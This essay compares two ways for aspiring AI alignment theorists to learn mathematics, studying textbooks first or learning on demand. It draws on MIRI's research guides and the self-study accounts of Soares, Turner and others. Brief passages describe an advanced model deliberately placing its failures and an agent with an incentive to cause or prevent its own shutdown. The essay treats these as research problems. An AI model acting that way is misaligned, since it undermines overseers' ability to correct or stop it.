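# Textbooks First or Mathematics on Demand: How Aspiring Alignment Theorists Should Learn

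## What the two sides disagree about

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment theory is the branch that relies more on mathematics and conceptual argument than on experiments with trained models. Some researchers tell aspiring theorists to work through a list of mathematics textbooks before attempting research, while others tell them to start on a research problem and learn the mathematics it turns out to need. They have argued mostly on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish their work, and on the Effective Altruism Forum.

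### The first month on each plan

Textbook-first study means completing a planned course of textbooks before attempting research. A newcomer with a year of savings, some calculus and linear algebra, and a list of a dozen textbooks would have to finish one a month, which would leave no time for research that year. Her first book would probably be on set theory, because mathematicians state most of their subject in its terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, gives that reason for starting there in its research guide, and it also wants readers to have some fluency in computation, logic and probability before they turn to its open problems. She would spend the first month studying sets, functions and the different sizes of infinity, and doing the exercises. By the end of it she could write a short proof but would not have opened a paper on alignment. MIRI is less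 strict than this, and lets readers of its guide skip a book they dislike or take the books in any order.

Just-in-time learning means learning a piece of mathematics when a problem one is working on calls for it. It is also called "lazy" learning, after programs that put off a calculation until something needs the result. *Getting started independently in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an advocate of the method, advises newcomers to start reading papers and forum posts straight away and to let themselves get distracted by whatever interests them. Instead of taking notes, they write down questions about what is missing, what is unclear and what they think is wrong. A question they keep coming back to becomes their project, even if nobody else cares about it.

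Suppose her question is about debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one recent version, a formula bounds the "circuit complexity" of one of the players, roughly the number of elementary logical steps its computation takes. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes tightening that bound or showing that it can't be tightened. She doesn't know the term, so she opens a complexity textbook at the chapter on circuits and reads until she can follow the formula. At the end of the month she has a few pages of failed attempts and a patchy grasp of one chapter, which she may also overrate. *Getting started independently in AI safety* gives a first-hand account of reading machine-learning papers, believing the reading had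 gone well, and discovering otherwise when a later project needed the techniques.

A newcomer with a bachelor's degree in AI and about three years of savings raised this question in the comments under *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth. The newcomer wanted to find out quickly whether the work would suit them. If success were certain, they wrote, it would make sense to study the fundamentals a lot more before trying research. Since it wasn't, they planned to try to solve AI safety for eight weeks and write up the results. The answer was that eight weeks was a little short and 12 to 16 would be more appropriate. The newcomer's reason for starting research early was to test their fit, which is separate from any claim that people learn mathematics better that way.

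### Why the theory needs so many kinds of mathematics

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) defines alignment research as work on making and using AI systems that do what people intend, cause no harmful side effects and stay under the control of the people who oversee them. The institute chose the 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and they span mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

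Debate alone draws on much of that range. The debaters play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Game theorists look for an equilibrium of this game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, and check whether the players are honest in it. The stated aim of UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is to direct AI agents to desirable equilibria. Complexity theory, which measures how much computation a problem takes, is relevant because the judge is weaker than the debaters. Theorists use it to study what a weak judge can verify with the help of strong players it does not trust. Training the debaters involves learning theory, which deals with how a system's training shapes its behaviour on new cases. The concern in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is that a model can do well by the measure used in training and still act unsafely in a different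 setting.

Nor can the theorist always take a theorem off the shelf. A typical guarantee in learning theory promises a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated error. With ε = 0.001, a system that makes a million decisions gets about a thousand of them wrong. Standard theory treats those failures as falling at random, in line with the distribution of the data. In its alignment team's research agenda, UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls its failures strategically. A thousand scattered mistakes may do little harm where a thousand chosen ones would do a great deal. To repair the guarantee the theorist has to know which step of the proof used the randomness, and a quick look at the statement of the theorem will not reveal that. (The institute expects such guarantees to form only one part of a case for safety, beside other evidence.)

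Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that aims to describe agents, meaning things that pursue goals, mathematically. It covers decision theory (how an agent should choose), logical uncertainty (how confident to be in a mathematical claim one has neither proved nor refuted), and self-reference (how an agent reasons about a world that contains the agent). Logic and probability matter more here than in most work on debate.

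### Amount, order and trigger

The choice between textbooks and problems involves three separate questions: how much mathematics a theorist should know, in what order to learn it, and what should prompt them to study a given topic.

How much mathematics to learn and in what order are separate questions. In his *Study Guide* (2021), Wentworth recommends more study than he expects most alignment researchers would, but also says that skipping prerequisites is often a good idea. Someone who learns only on demand may, after ten years of hard problems, know more mathematics than someone who read twelve books and stopped.

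The dispute about order involves two questions that people tend to confuse. One is whether to learn mathematics before doing research, and the other is whether to learn each subject before the subjects that build on it. Backfilling means using a result first and learning its groundwork later, and a learner can do this even while studying only mathematics.

The two sides disagree about what should prompt a learner to take up a topic. A textbook-first learner takes it up because the plan has reached it, and a just-in-time learner because she is stuck. Backchaining, which means working backwards from a goal or problem to what one must learn for it, doesn't fit neatly into either camp because it can produce a plan. In the replies to *Getting started independently in AI safety*, one reader thought that some people would do better to go through *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, an introductory course on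 training systems by reward, before attempting a project in that area. Another answered that they could attempt the project, find themselves hopelessly out of their depth, and take the course then. Both learners end up taking the same course, but the second knows why she needs it after a failed start, which the second reader conceded could be demoralising. The prompt need not be research, either. In the comments under Wentworth's post, a commenter called Steve, who took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 and later received a grant offer, says he finds it much easier to study a topic in order to do something with it than simply to study it. He began by studying in order to give a talk for beginners.

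The two sides disagree about how much mathematics to learn before starting, though everyone recommends some and nobody recommends all of it. The advocate of just-in-time learning calls prerequisites in mathematics, probability and software important, and objects only that some people push them too far. MIRI wants a basic understanding of three subjects. Gergely and Kōshin set the entry point higher in *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course*, which offered six weeks of introductory material for people with the proficiency of a university mathematics major, with or without the degree. The newcomer with calculus and linear algebra probably falls short of that. She may lack mathematical maturity, the general ability to read and write proofs and handle unfamiliar definitions, more than she lacks any particular topic. Learning on demand requires this maturity, because a person who cannot follow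 a proof cannot look up a theorem and adapt it within a week.

Among people who have that ability, much of the remaining disagreement is about recognition, which means knowing that a tool exists and noticing when a problem needs it, rather than being able to use it. Just-in-time learning works when learners can tell what they need. The newcomer knew which chapter to open because the formula about debate had the word "circuit" in it. A problem that nobody has yet put into mathematical form gives no such clue. This is why Wentworth argues for breadth. He says a first exposure to a subject teaches what kinds of question it answers and what one could look up later, and that further study of the same subject adds less and less. But textbooks are not obviously good at teaching recognition. The exercises at the end of a chapter on circuits all require circuits, and Wentworth complains that most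 courses give little practice in applying ideas from one field to another.

### A field without a syllabus

In a settled subject, the dispute would be minor. A student of structural engineering can trust the required courses because generations of engineers have found out which mathematics their problems use. Alignment theory is preparadigmatic, meaning that the field has not yet agreed on its problems, methods or standards of success. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* compares it with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's account of optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and addressed much of his book to rival schools. Wentworth concludes that nobody currently knows what the right combination of background knowledge is.

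If learners can't predict which mathematics they will need, both sides can claim support from that. One side can say learners should study many tools in advance. The other can say they shouldn't spend years on tools they may never use when a few weeks with a problem might narrow the list. Which conclusion follows depends on how often learners can tell, from working on a problem, what mathematics it needs. Wentworth advises people who already have a broad technical background to try the problem and see how it goes. He advises school and university students to build up their knowledge, perhaps with a summer research project to find out which tools are useful.

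The field is also more settled in some places than in others. tsvibt wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* after about a decade of work on the problem (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's). According to tsvibt, there is no list of the problems, and nobody can get the necessary understanding by reading. Yet UK AISI publishes ten numbered subproblems on debate alone, with papers to read first. tsvibt might well reply that these are not the core problems, having warned in the same post that people who discuss only neat mathematical or empirical things are searching under the streetlight. That may be right, but a newcomer can still work backwards from a problem about debate to a reading list in an afternoon, which she can't do from the question of what an agent is.

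### What kinds of evidence there are

Forum arguments are the most common kind of support. They can raise considerations a learner would have missed, and readers can check the reasoning, but they provide no measurements. tsvibt is unusually frank about this, warning readers that the advice sounds confident but comes without evidence or justification.

Personal testimony at least describes something that happened, but its main defect is survivorship bias, because most people who write guides to the field stayed in it. Suppose 200 people try textbooks first and 10 become researchers, while 50 learn on demand and 5 become researchers. A forum reader would then find twice as many success stories for textbooks, even though learning on demand had twice the success rate, at 10% against 5%. Even the true rates would not show which route works better, because people choose their own, and those who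 find proofs easy may be the ones who skip the books. Wentworth concedes a related bias, writing that researchers' recommendations differ wildly and usually match the paths they took themselves.

Accounts from people whose route went wrong are rarer, which makes them more valuable. In the comments under Wentworth's post, a seventh-year doctoral student whose thesis is unlikely to apply to alignment warns others against finishing a PhD merely as preparation. A reviewer there thought the post's advice was sound but still wanted a report from someone who had got started by following it.

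Training programmes can do better, because they know how many people they admitted. The most important one here is MATS, formerly SERI MATS, a mentored research fellowship in AI safety that has run in cohorts since the early 2020s. LessWrong's index page *MATS Program* lists retrospectives on several cohorts, an analysis of what alumni went on to do, and participants' own accounts, the latest from May 2026. These reports can cover people who left as well as those who stayed. But the programme's staff have an interest in making it look good, admission filters out most beginners, and most of the research on that page involves experiments on trained models, so few of the people the reports can cover are theorists.

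Laboratory studies of learning can avoid self-selection by assigning learners to a method at random. *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education*, which addresses a related dispute, argues that this research favours simple, heavily guided exercises when a student first meets a topic, with later projects to pull the knowledge together and extend it. Its author works for a company that offers online mathematics courses, which is a reason to consult the experiments themselves. But the learners in those experiments usually work for only hours or weeks, on material whose answers the experimenter already knows. A direct test of the two kinds of advice would have to assign aspiring theorists to a route at random and judge their research years later.

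## The best-textbooks thread and MIRI's research guide

People who want newcomers to study before attempting research usually cite a 2011 LessWrong thread that ranks textbooks and the research guide that MIRI first published in 2014. Both consist of advice from people who had read a great deal, with no figures on how their readers fared. Neither author tells anyone to finish a list of books before trying research, though an older MIRI course list comes closer to that advice.

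### Which book, and whether to read one

In *The Best Textbooks on Every Subject* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser calls his years of self-education stupid and wasteful. He had learned from blog posts, encyclopedia articles, podcasts, popular books, video lectures and peer-reviewed papers, and later found that textbooks were usually the quickest and best way to learn new material, which is what they are designed for. This is one person's testimony, and it compares textbooks with other ways to study, not with doing research, so a learner who opens a textbook because she is stuck on a research problem is following his advice. He also says that learners should make progress by accumulation, not by random walks. That counts against studying whatever the current problem happens to need, but he doesn't develop the point.

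Most of the post is a request for recommendations. Readers could name their favourite textbook on a subject only if they had read at least two others on it, and they had to name the others and explain why their favourite was better. Muehlhauser explains these rules with a story. A popular LessWrong author had recommended Bertrand Russell's *A History of Western Philosophy*. When Muehlhauser objected that it was more polemical and less accurate than the other major histories, the author admitted he hadn't read much else in the field.

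The rule deals well with that fault, because someone who knows only one book on a subject can't tell whether the book is good or the subject is. But the order of reading can still skew the comparison. A person who reads three books on probability understands the third partly because of the other two, and may give its author the credit. The recommenders also report only which book they preferred, and nobody tested what they knew afterwards. And few people read three textbooks on one subject, so the recommenders are probably keener or more expert than the beginners they advise.

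Readers who followed the rule still disagreed. On elementary real analysis, the theory underneath calculus, two preferred other books to Walter Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*, while a third chose Rudin over three rivals. On probability, one reader put William Feller's textbook first and another ranked it below Grimmett and Stirzaker's. Some of the disagreement depends on the reader. One who praised a textbook on group representations for its pictures and worked numbers thought that many people learn best from concrete examples. Another agreed that many do, but said he didn't.

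The comparisons are also only between books on the same subject. Muehlhauser's compiled list covers music theory, organic chemistry, criminal justice and improvised theatre as well as topology and logic. It can help a newcomer choose Munkres over Armstrong on topology, but not decide whether an alignment theorist needs topology, or needs it this year.

### From 22 courses to the basics and one topic

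In January 2013, MIRI addressed the question of what to study with Louie Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*. ("Friendly AI" was MIRI's term for AI that reliably benefits people.) Helm had at first assumed that the problem was mostly programming, but had come to think it was mostly mathematics. He listed half a dozen items of outside reading and 22 university subjects, including cognitive science, functional programming, set theory, logic, quantum computing and category theory. At four courses a term, the subjects would take nearly three academic years. Helm asked readers who had already taken most of the courses to contact MIRI. He told the others to write if they needed guidance, or when they were ready to work there.

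This is close to textbook-first advice, though MIRI was more flexible in practice. One reader knew some of the material, mostly the purer mathematics, and was willing to learn the rest. They asked whether to get in touch and whether there were summer internships. The answer was yes, with a request for dates.

Nate Soares had used the course list as his own way in and had since joined MIRI. In November 2014 he replaced it with MIRI's research guide, dropping the recommendations on functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning. When a reader asked why, Soares said he thought Helm had picked subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while he had kept only what was directly necessary for understanding MIRI's current technical research. He also cut material within subjects. He called the old textbook on model theory,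 a branch of logic, "rather brutal", and since readers needed only its first two chapters or so, he replaced it with an introduction to logic. For provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, he asked readers to study five chapters, with four more for the enthusiastic. He put linear algebra and category theory in a list of extra tools, which he thought were often useful for new research but not necessary for understanding the existing work.

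Soares had in effect done the backchaining for his readers, so how much he asked them to study varied with the problem. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Research on corrigibility was so new in 2014 that he thought a paper or two would bring a reader up to date. A reader who preferred to study AI systems that rewrite themselves needed a textbook on first-order logic and then a series of papers.

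The 2014 version also described what was perhaps the shortest path to a job as a MIRI researcher. The candidate would study the materials, go a few times to the nearest workshop run by a MIRIx group (one of the outside groups whose basic expenses MIRI helped cover), then attend one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show that she could contribute. In the later version on MIRI's site, Soares wrote that researchers generally joined either by meeting the team at a workshop or by making progress on the research agenda independently and sending in their results. He thought the fastest way to start contributing was to read the posts on MIRI's research forum, see which problems people were working on, and solve one.

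He did want some study to come before this. In the later version, he advised readers to make sure of the basics, choose one interesting topic, study it in depth, and then try to contribute. That is much less than the whole list, and he told readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". If a research area didn't interest them, they should switch to another. He meant the guide to help people find out where they could contribute, and didn't want it to become an obstacle. He also didn't hold himself to Muehlhauser's rule. He passed on a recommendation for a game theory textbook by Steven Tadelis, saying he had heard good things about it but hadn't read it.

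The strongest complaint at the time came from a programmer trying to build a general AI in his spare time, who objected that the new list had no textbook on AI. He argued that a theory of safe AI would be useless if it depended on assumptions that every practical program has to violate. Soares answered with the example of Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described an algorithm that would play perfect chess if it had enough computing power. Shannon didn't need the practical game-playing techniques of his day to do that, but the engineers who later built a program to beat the world champion did need such techniques. Soares thought that alignment was still at Shannon's stage and that knowledge of practical AI would become crucial later.

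By 2016 MIRI had a second agenda focused on machine learning, and by 2019 its revised guide listed machine learning, statistics and a general AI textbook among the basics. Machine learning had been on MIRI's list in 2013 but not in 2014. Game theory also became more prominent. Helm mentions it only in a closing line of further subjects to look into, but Soares considered it important for anyone who wanted to contribute to decision theory. Set theory, logic, computability and probability stayed on the list through every revision. MIRI's staff could predict the foundations they would need but not much beyond them, even though they chose the problems themselves. A newcomer who draws up a three-year plan alone will probably predict their needs less well.

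### Garrabrant's two answers

People also asked Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, what mathematics to study for agent foundations. Garrabrant (2018) gave two answers in *Fixed Point Exercises*. The first was that he had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. The second was to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, as 2 is for f(x) = x/2 + 1. A typical fixed point theorem states conditions under which a function must have one.

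Garrabrant considers the two answers very similar because fixed point theorems appear all over mathematics. His exercises include Brouwer's theorem from topology, Banach's from analysis, Lawvere's from algebra and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from logic. A person who can follow all of these has learned roughly the opening part of several undergraduate courses. Garrabrant bases his advice on his own experience, and he could judge the later classes less helpful only because he had taken some of them.

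The two answers differ as plans of study, though. Mathematics has so many subfields that someone taking the introductory class in each could go on for years. A set of exercises ends, and getting stuck on one gives the learner a reason to look something up. Garrabrant suggests using the exercises as a goalpost for learning introductory mathematics, and expects that people who don't know the terms can get most of the way with some searching online. He also says that the exercises aren't directly connected to AI safety, so the learner is studying mathematics on demand, but to solve a problem set rather than to do research.

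One reader of the exercises was already working this way. The reader would look up a theorem such as the intermediate value theorem, find that it belonged to analysis, get an introductory analysis textbook and repeat the process with the next exercise. The reader worried about taking a poor route through the material and asked Garrabrant for a reading list.

### Against "study, then contribute"

By March 2019 MIRI was giving newcomers advice that looks like the opposite of a reading list. The MIRI research team signed the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page lists it under Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI. The team wrote it with MIRIx groups in mind. The guide addresses how anyone could do real research in an afternoon when even a summer internship felt too short, a question the team sometimes heard.

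Demski and his colleagues reply that the question assumes researchers first learn what others have worked out and then add to it. They think this assumption encourages people to absorb information for its own sake. There is always more to learn, and it is hard to predict how much a person needs to know before doing original work, so a learner who waits to feel qualified may wait indefinitely. They recommend letting one's questions determine how often to go back to papers and proofs. The institute that published the reading list therefore also recommends just-in-time learning.

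They also describe a procedure in which the learner starts by writing down what she doesn't know how to do or feels confused about. If nothing comes to mind, she assumes she must know how to solve the whole problem and writes out the solution until she gets stuck. She picks the question that interests her most and writes down everything she thinks she knows about it, without worrying at first whether it is true. Then she sharpens her claims until each is definitely true or false, looking for the simplest case that still confuses her.

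The shutdown problem, which Soares's guide lists under corrigibility, shows how far a beginner can get this way. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Suppose a newcomer proposes giving the agent 10 points for finishing its task and r points for shutting down on command. If r is more than 10, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, and if r is less than 10, it gains by stopping them. So r has to be exactly 10, a definite claim she has reached using only arithmetic.

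She might next ask what happens if the agent has only a probability p of finishing the task. Continuing is then worth 10p points on average, so r has to equal 10p, and the designer has to know p as well as the agent does. She now has a reason to study probability. She also has a reason to read the existing papers, because Soares warns that even with a complete solution to the incentive problem, the designer would still have to specify what counts as shutting down.

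But not every question starts with arithmetic. Turning a hunch into a statement that is definitely true or false is a large part of mathematical maturity, and many beginners can't yet do it. MIRI's team advises the listener in a discussion to write the speaker's claims in logic and turn informal arguments into proofs, and calls type theory very helpful for this. To do so, the listener must already know some logic. The team also recommends setting aside external measures of progress and following one's own taste. That may help a hesitant person begin, but someone with poor taste could follow it for a year without finding out that it is poor.

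Demski and his colleagues leave room for reading a good many papers. They suggest that groups spend fewer than half their meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, on existing material. They object to a reader assuming that other people know exactly what she needs to know. In support of their procedure, they say that much of the progress at MIRI happens in a similar way. This is first-hand evidence, but it concerns people MIRI had already chosen to hire, and it may not apply to a newcomer who knows a little calculus.

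In the same month, MIRI added a note at the top of the research guide, advising readers who wanted to know about its problems to start with "Embedded Agency", an introduction to its agent foundations research, and with the field guide. They could then use the books and papers to pursue the topics that interested them, so the textbooks now came after an introduction to the problems.

In September 2021 a forum user asked whether the reading list was still up to date and sufficient for contributing to MIRI's newer work. A researcher who had started at MIRI in 2015 answered that the list had barely changed since before then, and admitted having read basically none of the books. This shows that MIRI didn't require the list, but a researcher may still need the subjects, which people can learn from other books or at university.

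The researcher still defended the thinking behind the list, saying that people in a preparadigmatic field should concentrate on breadth and foundations, and that those who want to understand minds should give some extra attention to subjects such as logic, probability and algorithms. But anyone planning to spend two years on mathematics and then ask MIRI for a job should discuss the plan with someone at MIRI first. People who wanted to understand how minds work so much that they would continue even if MIRI switched to global poverty should instead ask what agent foundations could do for their own attempt to save the world, and start by learning some mathematics. The researcher had no better suggestion for which mathematics to learn than the existing list, so people who start from their own question may still begin with a textbook.

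### What became of the guide

MIRI added another note in June 2022, saying that it was hiring less. It referred newcomers to the field guide, Wentworth's advice on independent research and a set of conversations from late 2021. By then the institute had changed direction more than once. According to MIRI (2024), from 2013 it focused on agent foundations and on helping the wider alignment field start well. Between 2017 and 2020 it moved to engineering-heavy alignment research. A student who began Helm's 22 courses in January 2013, taking four a term, would have finished around the end of 2015. By then Soares had replaced the list, and MIRI's move to engineering was little more than a year away.

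In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that the institute had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt AI development. In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Demski (2024) wrote in August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured funding. In December MIRI said it still supported some alignment research, but its new focus was informing policymakers and the public.

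These decisions were about how much time is left and what governments might do, so they aren't evidence for or against any way of learning mathematics. The chapters on logic and probability are as good as they were, but the team that the guide prepared people to join no longer exists. In 2014 Soares invited anyone who set out to follow the guide to let him know, and offered guidance and encouragement. A newcomer who works through the same books today has to find someone else to tell her when she has read enough to start.

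## People who studied their way through the lists

Soares studied from MIRI's course list before he replaced it. In August 2013 he was a software engineer at Google, reading through Helm's subjects in his spare time, and by April 2014 he was working for MIRI. Several people have since tried something similar and kept public records. Some of these include dates and hours, but the writers chose their own routes and mostly judged their own progress.

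### Soares's eighteen weeks

Soares described his self-study in *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014). He had degrees in computer science and economics, had won regional mathematics competitions at school, and had taken university courses in multivariable calculus and real analysis, but he had never formally studied mathematical logic. Between 11 August and 12 December 2013 he read seven textbooks, finishing five. He put the total at slightly under 500 hours, about twelve weeks of full-time work, which he fitted around his job.

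The first two books were on psychology. The others covered category theory, set theory, model theory, computability and provability logic, and he read only half of the books on model theory and provability. He also studied some of MIRI's papers and wrote summaries of two. He read each book, did the exercises and wrote out the hard parts in his own words. He skipped exercises that looked tedious if he was sure he knew the material. When he finished a book he started the next immediately, and he usually drafted a review of the finished one that Sunday.

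He struggled badly with model theory. In *On learning difficult things*, which he wrote about ten weeks in, he says he needed three passes through each chapter. On the first he could check every step of a proof without understanding what was going on. On the second he learned what the theorems meant, and on the third why anyone would want to prove them. He spent only 30–50% of his planned study time studying, compared with a usual rate that he guessed was 80%. He thought he should have read a logic textbook first, because he was familiar with logic but had never practised it. When he read one afterwards he found it easy, and he decided that the wrong order had been an efficient way to learn both subjects, though he wouldn't recommend it to anyone else.

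He also lost whole days to small slips, such as misreading a word or misremembering a definition. Another person could have corrected these in seconds, even someone who knew no more than he did. His main advice was therefore to study with a friend, which he hadn't managed to do himself. Instead he explained the material to a text file, and sometimes exercises he hadn't been able to begin became easy.

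In December he went to a MIRI workshop on logic. He was invited for the first two days and could stay longer if things went well. He stayed, and helped Benja Fallenstein find a result about AI systems that build their own successors. MIRI made him an unpaid research associate in January and a full-time researcher in April. About a year after the workshop, he reported having written twelve papers, nine as the main author.

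He was still reading when he started research. His review of Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* is dated 17 February 2014, two months after the workshop. He later thought the two psychology books had little to do with MIRI's research, although one had helped him personally. He told readers with a similar background to start with well under half of what he had read: Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory*, then *Computability and Logic*, then the first two chapters of the model theory book.

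The reviews also showed Soares's competence and drive to the right people, which he says played a part in his success. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, was among those who praised his reviews in the comments on *Book Review*, the review of Halmos that Soares wrote as So8res (2013). Someone who had read the same books in private would have learned the same logic, but MIRI might never have heard of them.

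Soares kept up his social life and took part in a novel-writing month in November, when his study time fell to 5–15 hours a week. But he lost a little weight, twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep, and thought his performance at Google had dropped from exemplary to good. He planned to slow down.

### Turner and the books he forgot

Alex Turner was a doctoral student in early 2018 when he became convinced that somebody had to solve alignment. By his own account, he remembered little formal mathematics or computer science. He had read Soares's posts, and he too began MIRI's research guide with Halmos. *Becoming Stronger*, which he published as TurnTrout, lists his reviews. After Halmos, they cover textbooks on AI, linear algebra, statistics, real analysis, reinforcement learning and computability, and later topology, differential equations and functional analysis.

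At first Alex Turner read about a textbook a month. In *Set Up for Success*, his review of Halmos, he warned readers not to waste an hour trying to make one of the book's constructions work like an efficient lookup in a computer program. A commenter offered to explain mathematics to anyone who asked, saying it would take almost no effort, an offer Soares would have welcomed in 2013.

Turner started research before he finished the guide. Within months he was writing up ideas on impact measures, which quantify how much an AI system's actions change the world so that designers can discourage side effects. He typed so much that he injured his wrists, which took two years to heal fully. He became somewhat depressed and read less, and for a long time he blamed the injury for his lost enthusiasm for textbooks.

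By early 2021 he had a different explanation: he hadn't been remembering what he read. The first books had taught him to write proofs and read equations fluently, but later books added less of this general skill. He estimated that he had forgotten about 95% of the content, even though he had done dozens of exercises and thought hard about the definitions. Four months after reading a third of a graph theory textbook, he could barely remember what had been new in it. Real analysis was an exception, which he attributed to using it regularly in his research. In early 2020 he failed an interview because he couldn't do an integral from high-school calculus, a subject he had revised the previous spring, and he then went back to studying algebraic topology.

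Turner's account is useful evidence on the main dispute, although it comes from one person's memory. He retained mathematical maturity and the subject he was using. An advocate of just-in-time learning would expect him to retain the subject, but the maturity came from textbooks, and he had it before he had much research to apply it to.

His remedy was spaced repetition, in which a program shows the learner flashcards at growing intervals so that each comes up again before she is likely to forget it. After 71 days he had about 900 cards on mathematics and said he was studying them for roughly 30 minutes a day. The program's log for the last 90 days shows that he averaged 12 minutes on the days he studied, with more towards the end. He also advised reading several subjects at once, choosing easier books, and leaving a book once he had its central ideas. He admitted he had finished books partly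 because it looked better on his résumé. One reader had tried several times to make a habit of flashcards and disagreed with Turner about their importance. Another put everything into the program and burned out.

In 2022, at the end of his PhD, Turner was more critical of his reasons for studying. He had studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he wanted the answers and partly because he felt he owed a debt until he knew as much as the researchers he admired. A list of prerequisites always gave him something definite to do next, and he thought he would have felt adrift without one. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, had suggested that he put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner told himself he should read more papers first. He later called this a rationalisation, because nobody feels ready for that exercise.

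Turner was still proud of having learned the mathematics. Two of his papers earned spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and he took a research post at the University of California, Berkeley. But he thought the impact measure he had developed was pointless for aligning AGI and he should have left the topic much earlier. The textbooks he studied had prepared him to prove theorems, but he didn't think they had helped him choose which ones to prove. One reader thought Turner was being hard on himself, since most of these supposed mistakes looked like normal ways to learn and do a PhD.

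### Later students of the same lists

David Udell followed in May 2022 with *Math Upskilling Notes* (Udell, 2022), which covers Halmos on sets, Axler on linear algebra, and E. T. Jaynes on probability. He drew on the MIRI guide, Wentworth's plan and Muehlhauser's thread, and named Soares and Turner among his inspirations. The notes record what he studied but include no later assessment of which parts he used. Turner had read Soares, and Udell had read both, so one success influenced what the others tried. These three careers are therefore closer to one method passed along than to three independent trials of it.

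In June 2022 another student began six months of self-study on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. The grant was for mastering the background needed for alignment research, which is very close to textbook-first study. The student had to think hard about which reading would matter most, and suggested following curiosity, partly because a textbook takes a lot of energy. They had picked whatever mathematics sounded interesting from MIRI's guide and Wentworth's. Topology alone didn't motivate them, so they recommended a book that teaches it together with category theory. They thought the type theory text in MIRI's guide was rather difficult and mostly about something else.

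The student, whose grant was for preparation, also advised reading some concrete results from alignment research early, if only to see what kind of mathematics they require. This is a modest form of backchaining. The student doesn't mention any research of their own in the advice.

Another student's journal, begun in 2025, is useful because they wrote it without knowing how things would turn out. Three years earlier, they had quit a job in technology to take a computer science degree with a minor in mathematics. With one class left, they planned a summer of mathematics, articles, reading and small experiments on language models, and hoped to find a position by their graduation ceremony in November. They chose a category theory textbook on logic and a book of linear algebra problems, and conceded that this was more mathematics than their intended research needed. The titles of the later entries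 refer to a long stretch without tracked work, the ceremony, some published posts and another two untracked weeks, but not to a job.

A commenter on the first entry suggested that the author postpone any subject that wasn't clearly relevant and would take a lot of exercises to understand usefully. The commenter pointed out that mathematics undergraduates study full time and get through the equivalent of a few slim textbooks every few months. Someone studying alone alongside other work would do well to finish two a year, unless exceptionally driven. (Soares finished five in eighteen weeks.) The commenter thought that skimming gave most of the value in statistics and perhaps logic, but that a learner probably had to work through problems in linear algebra.

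By that rule, the author should have left the category theory book for later. The rule is harder to apply to Turner. Real analysis takes a great many exercises, and in early 2018, before he had a research topic, he might not have seen that he would need it. If he had postponed it, he would have gone without the subject that lasted best, at least until he needed it for his research. The rule works best for someone who already knows roughly what she will work on. The commenter claimed no expertise in self-study and had never worked through many exercises alone.

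In a more recent case, a former manager of MIRI's communications team began full-time technical research with Wentworth in January 2026 and spent the first part of the year mostly filling gaps in their background. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth gave them about a week of material to study. They were studying before doing research of their own, but Wentworth's existing work determined what they studied.

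### A formal course and a favourite textbook

A university course gives learners a fixed syllabus and someone to mark their work. One student took *Mathematics of Machine Learning* online through the University of Illinois in summer 2023, with support from the Long-Term Future Fund. The course had about 40 recorded lectures, with homework, exams and two short programming projects. Undergraduates paid $1,272 and graduate students $1,530, although anyone could watch the lectures for free.

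The student earned an A. To test what they had gained, they spent 40 minutes skimming a research paper on reinforcement learning. They recognised its references to PAC learning, a standard mathematical definition of what it means to learn from examples, and felt more confident that they could follow the rest. This is a little direct evidence that a course can teach someone to recognise an idea, but it doesn't show that the student could have used the idea to prove something.

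They found the course lonely. Help by email was slow and unpredictable, and they had only one video meeting with the instructor. Like Soares, they missed running into classmates and talking over a problem. The material was also hard enough that, despite getting an A, they concluded they probably weren't suited to theoretical alignment. They stopped studying machine learning in November 2023 and began a practical programming curriculum instead the following May. They wished they had spent more time on research at university. Another student, a language-software developer with a linguistics degree, had dropped out because the course was too hard.

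The student worried that people who struggled with such a course would give up on alignment. Soares's experience supports that worry. He read chapters of model theory that made no sense to him the first time, and MIRI hired him about six months later. A missing prerequisite or a poorly chosen book can make someone struggle as easily as a lack of ability can.

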